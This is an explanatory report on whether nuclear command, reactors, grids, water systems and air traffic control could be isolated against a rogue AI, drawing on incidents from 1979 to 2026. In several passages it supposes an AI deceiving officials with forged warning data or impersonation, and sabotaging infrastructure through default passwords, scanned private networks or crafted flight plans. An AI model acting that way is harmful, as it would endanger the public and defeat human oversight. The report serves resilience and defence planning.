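Isolating the launchers does not protect against a mistaken order from someone entitled to give it. If false data persuaded a president that missiles were on their way, the president could order a launch with genuine codes. The safeguards at the silo would work as designed and still not stop the launch, because the codes verify who sent the order, not whether the attack is real. A rogue AI that could never reach a launcher might still cause a launch by corrupting the warning data or deceiving officials.

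On 9 November 1979, a training scenario accidentally got into the live warning computer at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. Screens there, at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, none of which had detected a launch, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack. The Air Force later built a separate site for tests.

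On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the warning was real, before any missiles would have been high enough for ground radar to detect. He reported a false alarm, because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and he did not trust the new system. The false warning had been caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and it is unclear how close the people above him would have come to doing so. But tension was very high, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders half expected an attack.

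People caught the first error because they could look at the original sensor readings, and the second because the attack made no military sense. A machine that wanted to start a war would try to avoid being caught in either way. It could invent a raid of hundreds of missiles, timed for a real crisis. It would also have to fake matching signals in satellites and radars, because the United States looks for agreement between the two before treating a warning as confirmed. The two systems work on different physical principles and have different crews, so a complete forgery would be very hard. Forging intelligence reports or convincingly imitating a foreign leader's voice might be easier, and could make officials more likely to believe an ambiguous signal.

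A rogue AI that still depended on data centres, power stations and human repairers would have a strong reason not to start a nuclear war. But it might still start one if it misjudged the consequences, or cause a false alarm by interfering with a warning system for another purpose.

### What modernisation adds

The United States is replacing most of its nuclear forces and much of the equipment used to command them. Cortino and Murphy warn that the new communications rely on internet-like networks and digital services, which may not have been proven under attack. The old system was built piecemeal over decades, which made it hard to maintain, but an intruder who understood one part would not necessarily understand another.

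More connections can also make the system harder to destroy. *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) opens with a question from General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, who asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400 of them. Spreading command out this way is a good defence against missiles but a weaker one against software attacks, because a single flaw might affect all 400 satellites if they ran the same program.

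AI has entered nuclear command slowly so far. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), think the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They mention the cybersecurity of nuclear command as one area where work continues. AI could help keep intruders out, but this use would also put an AI system inside the network it is supposed to protect.

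An AI that interpreted warning data would be more worrying. Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, point out that there are hardly any real nuclear attacks to train it on. A model that does well in simulations might fail in a crisis. An adversary could also tamper with its training data so that it ignored certain threats, and people might not notice until one of those threats appeared. Officers in a hurry may trust the AI's answer because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion.

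Requiring a human to make the final decision does little about these problems. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) argues that errors can spread through a complex system undetected, whether or not a person decides at the end. It proposes that governments borrow from civil reactor regulation by setting a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch, then estimating the probability for each combination of AI and ordinary equipment. The aim is sensible, but the estimates would be very uncertain for a system that has never operated in a nuclear war and might face an adversary looking for its weak points.

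The 1979 alarm suggests a simpler precaution. Officers should be able to see the sensor readings through equipment that does not use AI, and should practise using it. If they saw only an AI summary, they would have nothing to check it against.

Some governments might want more automation. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders. Under certain conditions, the system could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer, so even Perimeter kept a person in the chain. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether a fully automated threat would be more frightening. Their experiment involved more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public, according to *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, a Bulgarian summary of their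 work by Fakti.bg.

In the scenario, Russia had attacked Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. Some participants read that people controlled the strike, and others read that a machine would launch it if it detected NATO forces. In the automated version, the public were over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the politicians were about 9 per cent more likely to support backing down. Many people did not change their minds, but even a moderate effect gives a government some reason to automate its nuclear strikes, or to pretend that it has.

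### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". DW reported that it was the first such statement by the two countries. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022.

These promises differ in scope. The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the French and British policy covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). "Informing" includes the warning and assessment that come before the decision, the stage at which a false alarm would have its effect. The Biden administration also used the broader wording in its domestic policy, according to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National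 Security* (Liang, 2024).

American law has so far done little more than state a principle. The U.S. Congress' defence act for 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*) makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The section also covers the checking of messages from commanders, but it sets no penalties and creates no inspections.

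A Senate committee went further in June 2026 with a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate the final bill, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its prospects uncertain.

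The nuclear states have been much less willing to accept demands from anyone else. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

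Their stated reasons were mostly about the forum or the text. According to RSIS, Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The three Western powers complained that the resolution ignored AI's potential benefits, and China's reasoning was similar. Voting against the resolution therefore did not mean supporting automated launches. India has since told the UN that humans should make the decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). But Russia, which has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, has made no public pledge as explicit as Biden and Xi's.

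Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The agreement, as Bessent described it in remarks quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons by name. The same day, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

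An agreement from September may be more useful in an emergency. The United States and China said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A government that saw a suspicious warning could then ask the other about it. The channel would need strong authentication, since a rogue AI might try to impersonate the government being contacted.

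No outsider can check whether any state keeps its promise. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Korea Times points out that the Shenzhen declaration did not mention negotiations on a three-way arms-reduction treaty. Even while New START inspections were running, inspectors counted missiles and warheads but had no right to examine the software that controls them. Software is also harder to verify than missiles, which are hard to hide from satellites, because a state could install a program in an afternoon and remove it before a visit.

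### Reactors

Power reactors are easier to isolate, and in the United States the law requires it. Since 2009, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required each plant to follow an NRC-approved cybersecurity plan that protects the computers and networks used for safety, physical security and emergency response.

The NRC's guidance describes a five-level model. Level 4, the most protected, holds the safety and security systems, and level 0 is the public internet. Data may flow down from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but not back up. Plants usually enforce this with data diodes or leave out the connection. An office worker can therefore read the reactor's temperature but cannot send the reactor commands over the network.

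The NRC wrote the rule after a computer worm called Slammer got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. On 25 January 2003 the worm infected at least 75,000 computers worldwide, most of them within ten minutes. It reached the plant through a contractor's network, which had a connection to the plant owner's network that bypassed the firewall. From there it spread to the plant's own network and infected a Windows server that lacked a patch Microsoft had released six months earlier.

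The worm's traffic clogged the network. It disabled a display of the most important safety readings, such as core temperature, for nearly five hours, and the plant's process computer for more than six. The reactor had already been shut down for almost a year because of corrosion. The operators also had analogue instruments that showed the same readings and that the worm could not affect. If the reactor had been running, the operators' job would have been harder, but the equipment that shuts a reactor down did not depend on the display.

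That equipment carries out a scram, the rapid shutdown of a reactor. Sensors measure pressure, temperature, water level and so on, and if enough readings pass a limit, the protection system triggers the scram automatically. In the most common design, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. Cutting the current drops the rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Operators can also trigger a scram with a switch in the control room. As with the relief valve at the pumping station, the last step relies on physics, so even a power failure drops the rods.

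An intruder would find it much easier to shut a reactor down than to stop it from shutting down. At the Hatch plant in Georgia in 2008, an engineer updated a computer on the business network, and when it restarted, it reset data on the control network. The safety systems interpreted the missing data as a loss of cooling water and triggered an emergency shutdown, which lasted two days and was expensive but harmless. A rogue AI that caused the same fault at dozens of plants would not melt a core this way, but it could take a large part of the electricity supply off the grid at once.

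A scram stops a reactor's chain reaction but does not make the reactor safe by itself, because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. A large reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still makes about 200 just after shutdown, more than 30 an hour later and about 15 after a day. Pumps have to carry that heat away, and most existing plants need electricity to run them for long.

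At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck. But the earthquake also cut the grid supply, the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators, and all three cores melted. An AI trying to cause a meltdown would similarly have to cut a plant off from the grid, disable its diesel generators and keep people from cooling the core by other means.

American plants typically keep about a week's diesel fuel on site. Since Fukushima they have also had portable pumps and generators, with more in shared depots in Memphis and Phoenix. Staff can connect this equipment by hand, and most of it needs no computer network. That is probably the best protection against an AI attack on cooling, although a long regional blackout would leave many plants competing for fuel and the same trucks. Some newer reactor designs allow cooling to continue for three days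 without pumps or operators.

Malware can still cross a nuclear plant's air gap on removable drives or contractors' tools. In 2016 the operator of the Gundremmingen plant in Germany found two common viruses on a computer linked to the equipment that moves fuel rods, and more malware on 18 removable drives. The computer had no internet connection, and nobody had aimed the viruses at a power plant. Stuxnet showed that a targeted program can do damage by the same route. American plants also shut down to refuel every 18 months or two years, which brings in hundreds of contractors with their tools.

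Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the protection works in practice. NRC inspectors check each plant's cyber defences far more thoroughly than anyone checks a promise about nuclear weapons, but the Commission withholds their detailed findings because attackers could use them. Other countries have their own rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance is not binding.

New reactors may need closer attention than old ones. Many existing plants still use analogue protection equipment, which their owners are gradually replacing with digital systems as spare parts run out. Some developers of very small reactors want to operate them remotely, with few or no staff on site. A remote operator has to send commands in, so a data diode could not protect that link, and there might be nobody at the plant to throw the switch.

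## Can power and water systems run while cut off?

A reactor that loses its outside connections can shut down until they are restored, but homes and hospitals need electricity and water all the time. Both services are older than the internet, and most of their equipment can work without it. Waterworks are easier to isolate because a full water tower gives staff hours or days to fix a problem. A grid stores very little energy, so some problems must be fixed within seconds.

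### Why a grid is hard to isolate

At every moment, power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers use. The large generators on a grid spin in step, and in Europe their speed gives the alternating current a frequency of 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, other generators disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage.

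In Britain, losing up to 1,000 megawatts (MW) of supply should not take the grid's frequency below 49.5 Hz, and after a larger loss the frequency must return to that level within 60 seconds (MacIver et al., 2021, *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system*). On 9 August 2019 Britain lost more than 1,000 MW. Reserves stopped the fall in frequency in 45 seconds, according to Bialek (2019), but then a gas turbine failed, and at 49 Hz another 200 MW of small generators unexpectedly switched themselves off. Automatic relays cut off 1.15 million customers to keep power on for the rest. The frequency was back to normal within five minutes, and everyone had power again within about 40 minutes.

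Those relays measured the frequency locally and needed no outside signal, so isolation would not have stopped them. The slower work of running a grid depends much more on communications. Substations send readings to a control centre every few seconds, and software uses them to test whether the grid could survive the loss of any one line or power station. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, says these checks typically run every five or ten minutes. Without the readings, staff would not know which lines were close to their limits.

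Market auctions held the day before largely decide which power stations will run. If a grid company lost contact with the market, its staff would have to telephone instructions to each station. They could do that for a while, but scheduling mistakes can be serious. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 without any cyberattack. According to EPRI, fewer voltage-controlling power stations were scheduled that day than on any other day that year.

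Equipment in customers' homes is harder to deal with. Many home batteries, electric-car chargers and inverters (the boxes that turn a solar panel's output into alternating current) connect over the internet to their makers, who update the software and often decide when a device charges or feeds the grid. A home charger draws about 7 kilowatts, so some 143,000 of them starting in the same second would add 1,000 MW of demand, equal to the largest loss the British grid is supposed to absorb comfortably. Since 2022 British law has required new home chargers to wait for a random delay of up to ten minutes before responding, which spreads out the surge. But an intruder who controlled a maker's servers might be able to remove the delay with a software update.

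A grid company cannot prevent this by isolating its control centre, because the devices use the customers' broadband. It may not know what the devices are doing. In 2019 the British operator estimated that local networks carried about 2,000 MW of wind power and 2,000 MW of solar power that it could not see. The devices' makers would have to secure their servers, or stop sending commands in an emergency. Most inverters would keep working without the link to those servers, since they follow the grid's frequency.

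### Protection, islands and black start

Every important line and transformer has a protection relay, a device that opens a circuit breaker when it measures a dangerous current or voltage. Modern relays are small computers, and engineers can often change their settings over a network, but the relays keep protecting the equipment if someone disconnects the network. Crews can also drive to a substation and operate the breakers by hand, taking instructions by telephone or radio. This is much slower than operating them from a control room, and a utility that has spent twenty years removing staff from its substations may have few people who know how to do it.

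Operators can also split a grid into islands, each supplying its own customers. That would keep trouble in one region from spreading, but every island has to balance its own supply and demand. ENTSO-E (2021), the association of European grid operators, describes how Europe's grid split in two on 8 January 2021, leaving one part with too much power and the other with too little. Automatic measures stabilised both parts, and operators reconnected them about an hour later.

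An accidental island can fail much faster. WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, describes one that formed during a disturbance in Wyoming and collapsed within six seconds, before anyone could act. A planned island has a better chance of lasting if engineers draw its boundary where supply and demand roughly match and include power stations that can adjust their output quickly. The wider grid also loses the help that neighbours normally provide, so customers would probably have more power cuts.

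If the whole grid loses power, operators need a black start, which means restarting it without outside electricity. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, so operators begin with one that can start alone, such as a hydroelectric dam or a gas turbine with a diesel engine to turn it. That station powers a line to a larger one, which starts up and powers the next. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks so that no addition lowers the frequency too far. They match the timing of the alternating current in separately powered sections of the grid (islands) before joining them.

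Spain's operators restored the transmission grid about 16 hours after the 2025 blackout. They had hydroelectric dams, working control systems and power from France and Morocco. After an attack by a rogue AI, they might have neither working control systems nor power from abroad, and they might not be able to trust what their screens showed.

### Two attacks in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015 hackers caused power cuts in Ukraine, the first publicly traced to a cyberattack. The fullest account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute and E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The hackers had broken into the computers of three regional electricity companies more than six months earlier, through infected Word and Excel files, and had stolen the passwords they needed to reach the control networks. On the afternoon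 of the attack they took over the operators' workstations and used the companies' own software to open the breakers.

About 225,000 customers lost power. The E-ISAC report counts at least 27 substations and suggests that the true number was higher. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from an Idaho National Laboratory programme, puts the number at more than 50.

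The hackers also tried to slow the repairs. They wiped workstations and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. They overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not have closed the breakers even with new computers. At one or more companies, they set the backup power supply to cut out.

Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power returned within one to six hours, according to the lecture notes OT Security Notes (2026), but the computer systems took months to recover fully. According to a government alert on CISA's website, all three companies were still operating under constraints when American investigators reported about two months later. Closing the breakers restored service but did not repair the intruders' damage, so the companies had to run the grid in that condition through the winter.

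The second attack came just before midnight on 17 December 2016. It hit a single transmission substation outside Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the capital's power consumption at that hour. The operator switched to manual control and began restoring power in 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018). The outage lasted just over an hour.

The software that security companies linked to this attack is more relevant to a rogue AI. E-ISAC and SANS's *Modular ICS Malware* (2017) describes a program that could send commands to breakers in the equipment's own protocols. Its start dates were built in, and some parts could map the surrounding equipment automatically, so it did not need to contact its developers. The security company Dragos confirmed that the attackers had used it in Kyiv, and ESET thought so too, though the grid company had not reported finding it. Like Stuxnet, the program could do its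 damage at a site already cut off.

One of the attackers' tools was supposed to disable the protection relays, but errors in its code made it fail. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes Dragos researcher Joe Slowik's theory that the attackers expected staff to rush to restore power, which would have sent a surge through unprotected equipment. The damage could have made the outage last months, although other safeguards might have prevented it. Crews who restore power by hand should therefore check the relays before closing the breakers, even if that delays restoring power to customers.

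### The attack on Poland

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, describes how the attackers logged in to controllers with default passwords and corrupted the software or deleted files. The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely.

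The farms kept generating and the grid stayed stable, which is good evidence that a wind farm does not need a constant link to the control centre. The grid company still needs some way to tell a farm to reduce its output, and without the link it might have to send someone to the site on a windy night with little demand. The attackers had enough access to interrupt the farms' output, but CERT Polska calculates that Poland could have lost it from all 30 at once without trouble.

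The attackers also tried to wipe the computers of a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked them. They got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska took more than three months to work out how, because the attackers had destroyed the device they came in through (*Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*).

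The attackers started at a wind farm, where they took over a mobile router. The router was on a private mobile network (a private APN), separate from the public internet, that the regional grid company used to reach its equipment. The network's settings let any device on it contact any other. The attackers scanned it and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password, then spent a week exploring the plant's control network.

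On the morning of the attack, the attackers stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with passwords, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff reset the controllers and loaded backups of their programs, and customers' heating never failed. But staff first assumed a contractor had made a mistake. They started repairs at about 7.30, while the attackers stayed in the network until after 10. Attackers who remain connected can undo repairs as fast as staff make them, so a plant should cut its outside links before starting repairs.

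CERT Polska blames the attack on a group that analysts link to Russia's security service, the FSB, while ESET and Dragos point to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### Practising a restart under attack

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has rehearsed a black start with hackers still in the system. Its RADICS programme, which ran from 2016 to 2020, aimed to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider. The programme built a small working grid on Plum Island, off Long Island in New York. E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* reports that its lines carried 13,200 volts. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes seven exercises in which volunteers from utilities tried to restore power to one important building while a team of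 hackers attacked them. The volunteers had to start one utility and use it to power the next, substation by substation.

False information was one of the main difficulties. If a screen shows that a substation has power when it does not, nobody will try to restore the power, and a whole area can stay dark. Researchers gave the volunteers separate sensors to check what the grid was doing, and an emergency communications network that the attackers could not use. One sensor picked up the faint radio signals a controller gives off, from a distance, and raised an alarm if they differed from those the controller gives off when running its normal software. Guri used the same effect to steal data from isolated computers.

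Tim Yardley, who led the work on the test grid, found through outdoor testing that some tools relied on assumptions that would probably not hold in a real emergency, according to the University of Illinois' *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*. By the last exercise, which lasted five days in October 2020, utility staff and the National Guard were running the tools without the researchers in charge.

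The programme also looked at what happens if a utility loses its control software. Engineers would then have to build a model of the grid by hand, with tens of thousands of points, which takes weeks. A prototype from Carnegie Mellon University builds one in minutes on an ordinary laptop. A utility could keep such a laptop in a locked cupboard, loaded with a recent copy of the grid data and never connected to anything.

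RADICS makes a black start under attack look possible, at least for a few small utilities with expert help close by. DARPA's account gives no restoration times, so it is hard to tell how close the volunteers came to the seven-day goal. T&D World points out that nobody has had to restart several utilities together without power, telephones or the internet. A national restart would involve hundreds of companies, with far fewer experts for each.

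### Minnesota's waterworks

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, describe the two best-documented cases. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the attackers shut down the well and the treatment plant, leaving only the water in the tower. The town asked residents to use less water for a few hours. Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, kept its system running by hand.

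Braham's staff isolated the damaged system, loaded a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. The water tower usually holds two days' supply, so they had time to spare. Plymouth found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, and disconnected them from the mobile network.

The Minnesota attacks were part of a larger wave. CISA counted more than 100 targeted water systems in at least 12 states in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Attackers usually got in through a controller that was wired directly to a mobile modem and visible from the public internet, often with a default password or none. As of late July, Minnesota officials had not said exactly how the attackers got in there (The Hacker News, 2026). Braham's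 mayor told The Bond Buyer that the hackers had used two internet ports that many of the towns had in common.

The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that the attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so the utilities could no longer see or control their equipment. Some systems flooded, and some lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. In Clayton County, Georgia, a pumping station failed for about three hours, and many of the county's 300,000 customers had to boil their water, according to FedTech's *Get Your Operational Technology Off the Internet* (2026).

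The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks. The method did not require a government or an advanced AI, because a program that scans the internet for modems and tries default passwords could reach hundreds of waterworks in a day.

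CISA (2026) told utilities on 30 July to disconnect their controllers from the internet as soon as possible and to route any remote access through a protected gateway. It warned even well-run utilities to look for unrecorded modems installed by suppliers. Nearly all utilities can disconnect, since Plymouth did it in the middle of an attack, but somebody has to visit each site.

### A day, a week and a month

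Suppose a water utility with ten field workers serves 20,000 people from one treatment plant and 16 remote sites, the number Plymouth had to disconnect. It cuts every outside link, and someone visits each remote site three times a day. The figures below are assumptions, and a real utility should replace them with its own.

| | One day | One week | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones | Internet phones stop at once; staff use mobiles or radios | Radios, if mobile masts have lost power | The same |
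| Staff | Overtime covers the visits | 28 extra shifts | About 120 extra shifts |
| Fuel, if mains power fails | 1,200 litres from a 4,000-litre tank | 8,400 litres, so the tank needs refilling | 36,000 litres, or nine tankfuls |
| Software licences | No effect | No effect | Programs that check in every 30 days may stop |
| Billing | No effect | Bills go out late | About $480,000 not yet billed |

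Many office phone systems now run over the internet, so when a utility is cut off from it, the telephones fail first, which the utility may not expect. Mobile phones can replace them while the masts have power, but a mast's batteries often last only a few hours. Handheld radios are a cheap backup, but staff need to know in advance which channel to use.

Staffing is the next limit. If each visit takes 40 minutes including the drive, visiting 16 sites three times a day takes four eight-hour shifts. That makes 28 shifts a week, nearly six people's full working time, and leaves four workers for the treatment plant, repairs and burst pipes. The staff could manage for a week, but after a month some would be ill or exhausted, and the utility would need retired workers or help from neighbouring utilities, which might have the same problem.

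Fuel matters only if the mains power also fails. A generator that burns 50 litres an hour then empties a 4,000-litre tank in 80 hours, so the utility needs a delivery on the fourth day. It also needs a delivery of treatment chemicals a few weeks later.

Licences and billing cause trouble more slowly. The utility can ask its software suppliers now for licences that work indefinitely without a connection. If it can't send bills for 8,000 accounts at $60 each, it has to borrow to pay its staff, but it can still supply water. So this utility could run for a week with modest preparation, if it had good luck with the mains. To run for the weeks to months that CI Fortify calls for, it would need stored fuel, spare parts and more trained people.

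An electricity company would reach the staffing limit sooner, because its crews already deal with storms and fallen trees, and a grid operating without its usual readings will have more faults.

### Minutes to break in, months to recover

Leo Simonovich of the equipment maker Siemens Energy writes in POWER magazine that AI can now find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while recovery takes months, but gives no source for the 15-minute figure. The attacks on power systems so far took longer to prepare. Intruders were inside the Ukrainian companies for more than six months, and 11 days passed between the first scans of the Polish mobile network and the damage. The attackers spent much of that time learning how unfamiliar equipment worked, which is the type of job that AI agents do quickly.

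Recovery has been faster than the slogan suggests, if recovery means that customers have power or water again. That took 90 minutes in Braham and at most six hours in Ukraine, though restoring the computers took months. But in these cases the pumps, breakers and transformers were undamaged, and there were enough people to reach them. A large transformer can take years to replace. A rogue AI could also attack the thousandth substation as easily as the first, and restoring a thousand would take far more crews than the Ukrainian attack did.

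Small utilities can afford several useful fixes. Changing default passwords and turning each controller's key to its "run" position are both free. The "run" position blocks remote changes to the controller's program, so staff should first check that nobody has already tampered with it. Keeping an off-line copy of each controller's program costs almost nothing, and both Braham and the Polish heating plant used such copies to recover. A day of practice on manual control costs some overtime pay.

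A private mobile network is the most debatable of the cheap repairs. It is worth having because it hides modems from anyone scanning the public internet, but attackers reached the heating plant in Poland through one. FedTech, which promotes companies that sell security equipment, argues that a private network would have stopped most of the summer's water attacks, and the FBI and EPA also suggest using one. CERT Polska advises treating a private network that the utility does not control as no safer than the internet. The utility should ask the telephone company to stop devices on the network from contacting one another, and put a firewall between the modem and the controller.

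Most small towns cannot replace their old controllers. The equipment lasts 20 to 40 years, and many models cannot verify who sent a command. Utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people make up most of the country's water systems, and many have nobody on staff who could find a forgotten modem. FedTech reports that since August a volunteer-backed centre has offered these utilities help through five private firms.

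## Can air traffic control be isolated without grounding aircraft?

Power and water companies can cut their outside links and keep serving customers, at least for a while. Air traffic control can do this only in part. Its radar, radio and controllers' displays can run on networks with no route to the internet. But flight plans come from airlines, and without them normal traffic would soon stop. If controllers lose radar or radio as well, they can keep aircraft on the ground and land the ones already flying.

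### What controllers need from outside

*Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles away* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio) describes how three types of American facility share air traffic control. A tower directs the take-off, an approach-control facility guides the aircraft as it climbs, and one of 22 regional centres takes over at high altitude. The order reverses on the way down. Each controller watches one block of airspace and hands the aircraft to the next controller.

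| Information | Where it comes from | How soon a controller misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voices | The control system's own radio sites | Seconds |
| Radar positions | Radar sites, some shared between centres | Seconds |
| Satellite-based positions | Broadcasts from the aircraft | Seconds, unless radar covers the same area |
| Handover details | The neighbouring facility | Minutes |
| Weather | Forecasters and sensors | Minutes in a storm, otherwise hours |
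| Flight plans | Airlines and pilots | Usually before take-off |
| Airline schedules | Airlines | Hours |

An air gap cannot keep false position reports out of air traffic control, because aircraft work out their positions from GPS and broadcast them by radio. Controllers can check these reports against radar, which is a good reason to keep the radar.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, already separates much of it from public networks. Its office systems and air traffic systems have separate security perimeters, according to *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The FAA's *Data Management* web page, last updated in 2017, describes a gateway that filters what passes between the air traffic systems and outside users. Airlines connect to the gateway, not directly to the air traffic systems.

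The FAA could send aircraft positions to airlines through a one-way data diode, but it also has to receive flight plans. With a complete air gap, someone would have to type each plan into the isolated system. The FAA handles more than 44,000 flights a day, or about 1,800 an hour on average. At an assumed two minutes per plan, that would keep about 60 people typing around the clock. The FAA could afford them, but it would need many more at busy hours, and a line of thunderstorms can change hundreds of routes at once.

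On 28 August 2023, Britain's flight-plan computer received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that included two navigation points with the same three-letter code, thousands of miles apart. The software could not work out the British part of the route, and it shut down to avoid giving controllers wrong data. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down within seconds. Staff then had to enter plans by hand and could manage only about 60 an hour. Controllers still had radar and radio, but airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day.

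A gateway that accepted only correctly written flight plans would still have accepted this one. A rogue AI could look for such a plan and file it through a hijacked airline account. Filtering therefore can't fully protect a system that has to accept outside data. A backup running different software would help more, since a plan that stopped one program would probably not stop the other.

### Emptying the sky

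The safe fallback has five steps, and controllers may carry out several at once:

1. Stop departures, so that every landing makes the problem smaller.
2. Restore contact with aircraft over backup radio, or through another facility.
3. Land flights at their destinations or divert them to other airports.
4. If radar is missing, space the remaining aircraft by procedure, using reported positions, heights and times.
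5. Restart with fewer flights than normal, and add more as systems prove reliable.

The third step can go quickly. On 11 September 2001 American controllers landed about 4,500 aircraft in under three hours, though they had working radar and radio. Fuel limits the time available, since a domestic airliner generally carries enough to reach its destination, fly on to an alternate airport and stay in the air for another 45 minutes.

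Controllers can reach pilots in several ways when the main radio fails. ABC News' *This redundant aviation safety net helps keep planes safe when controllers lose contact* lists text messages over a data link, portable radios and an emergency frequency. Towers can also signal permission to land with a green light. When both transmitters covering one block of airspace failed for about 90 seconds in May 2025, controllers at Denver's regional centre used the emergency frequency to move pilots to a working channel, according to NPR's *Denver air traffic controllers had 2-minute communications outage, FAA official says* (2025).

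Procedural spacing is older than radar. Pilots report when they pass agreed points, and the controller works out where each aircraft should be next. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014) requires a controller who does not receive an expected report to start asking for it within five minutes. According to the reference article *Procedural Control*, controllers keep aircraft either at different heights, usually at least 1,000 feet apart, or at the same height with enough time or distance between them.

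The second method requires much more space between aircraft. With radar, the normal minimum at high altitude is 5 nautical miles, according to FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar*. Without radar, a common minimum for aircraft on the same route and at the same height is ten minutes. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers 80 nautical miles in that time, so the minimum gap is 16 times as long. Traffic would fall by a smaller factor because controllers seldom space aircraft at the legal minimum, but a busy region could not run its normal schedule this way.

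Controllers also get little practice. In AVweb's *Say Again? #17*, one at Atlanta's regional centre writes that colleagues work without radar too rarely to stay proficient. Procedural spacing looks adequate for landing aircraft after departures have stopped, but much less adequate for running an airline timetable for a month.

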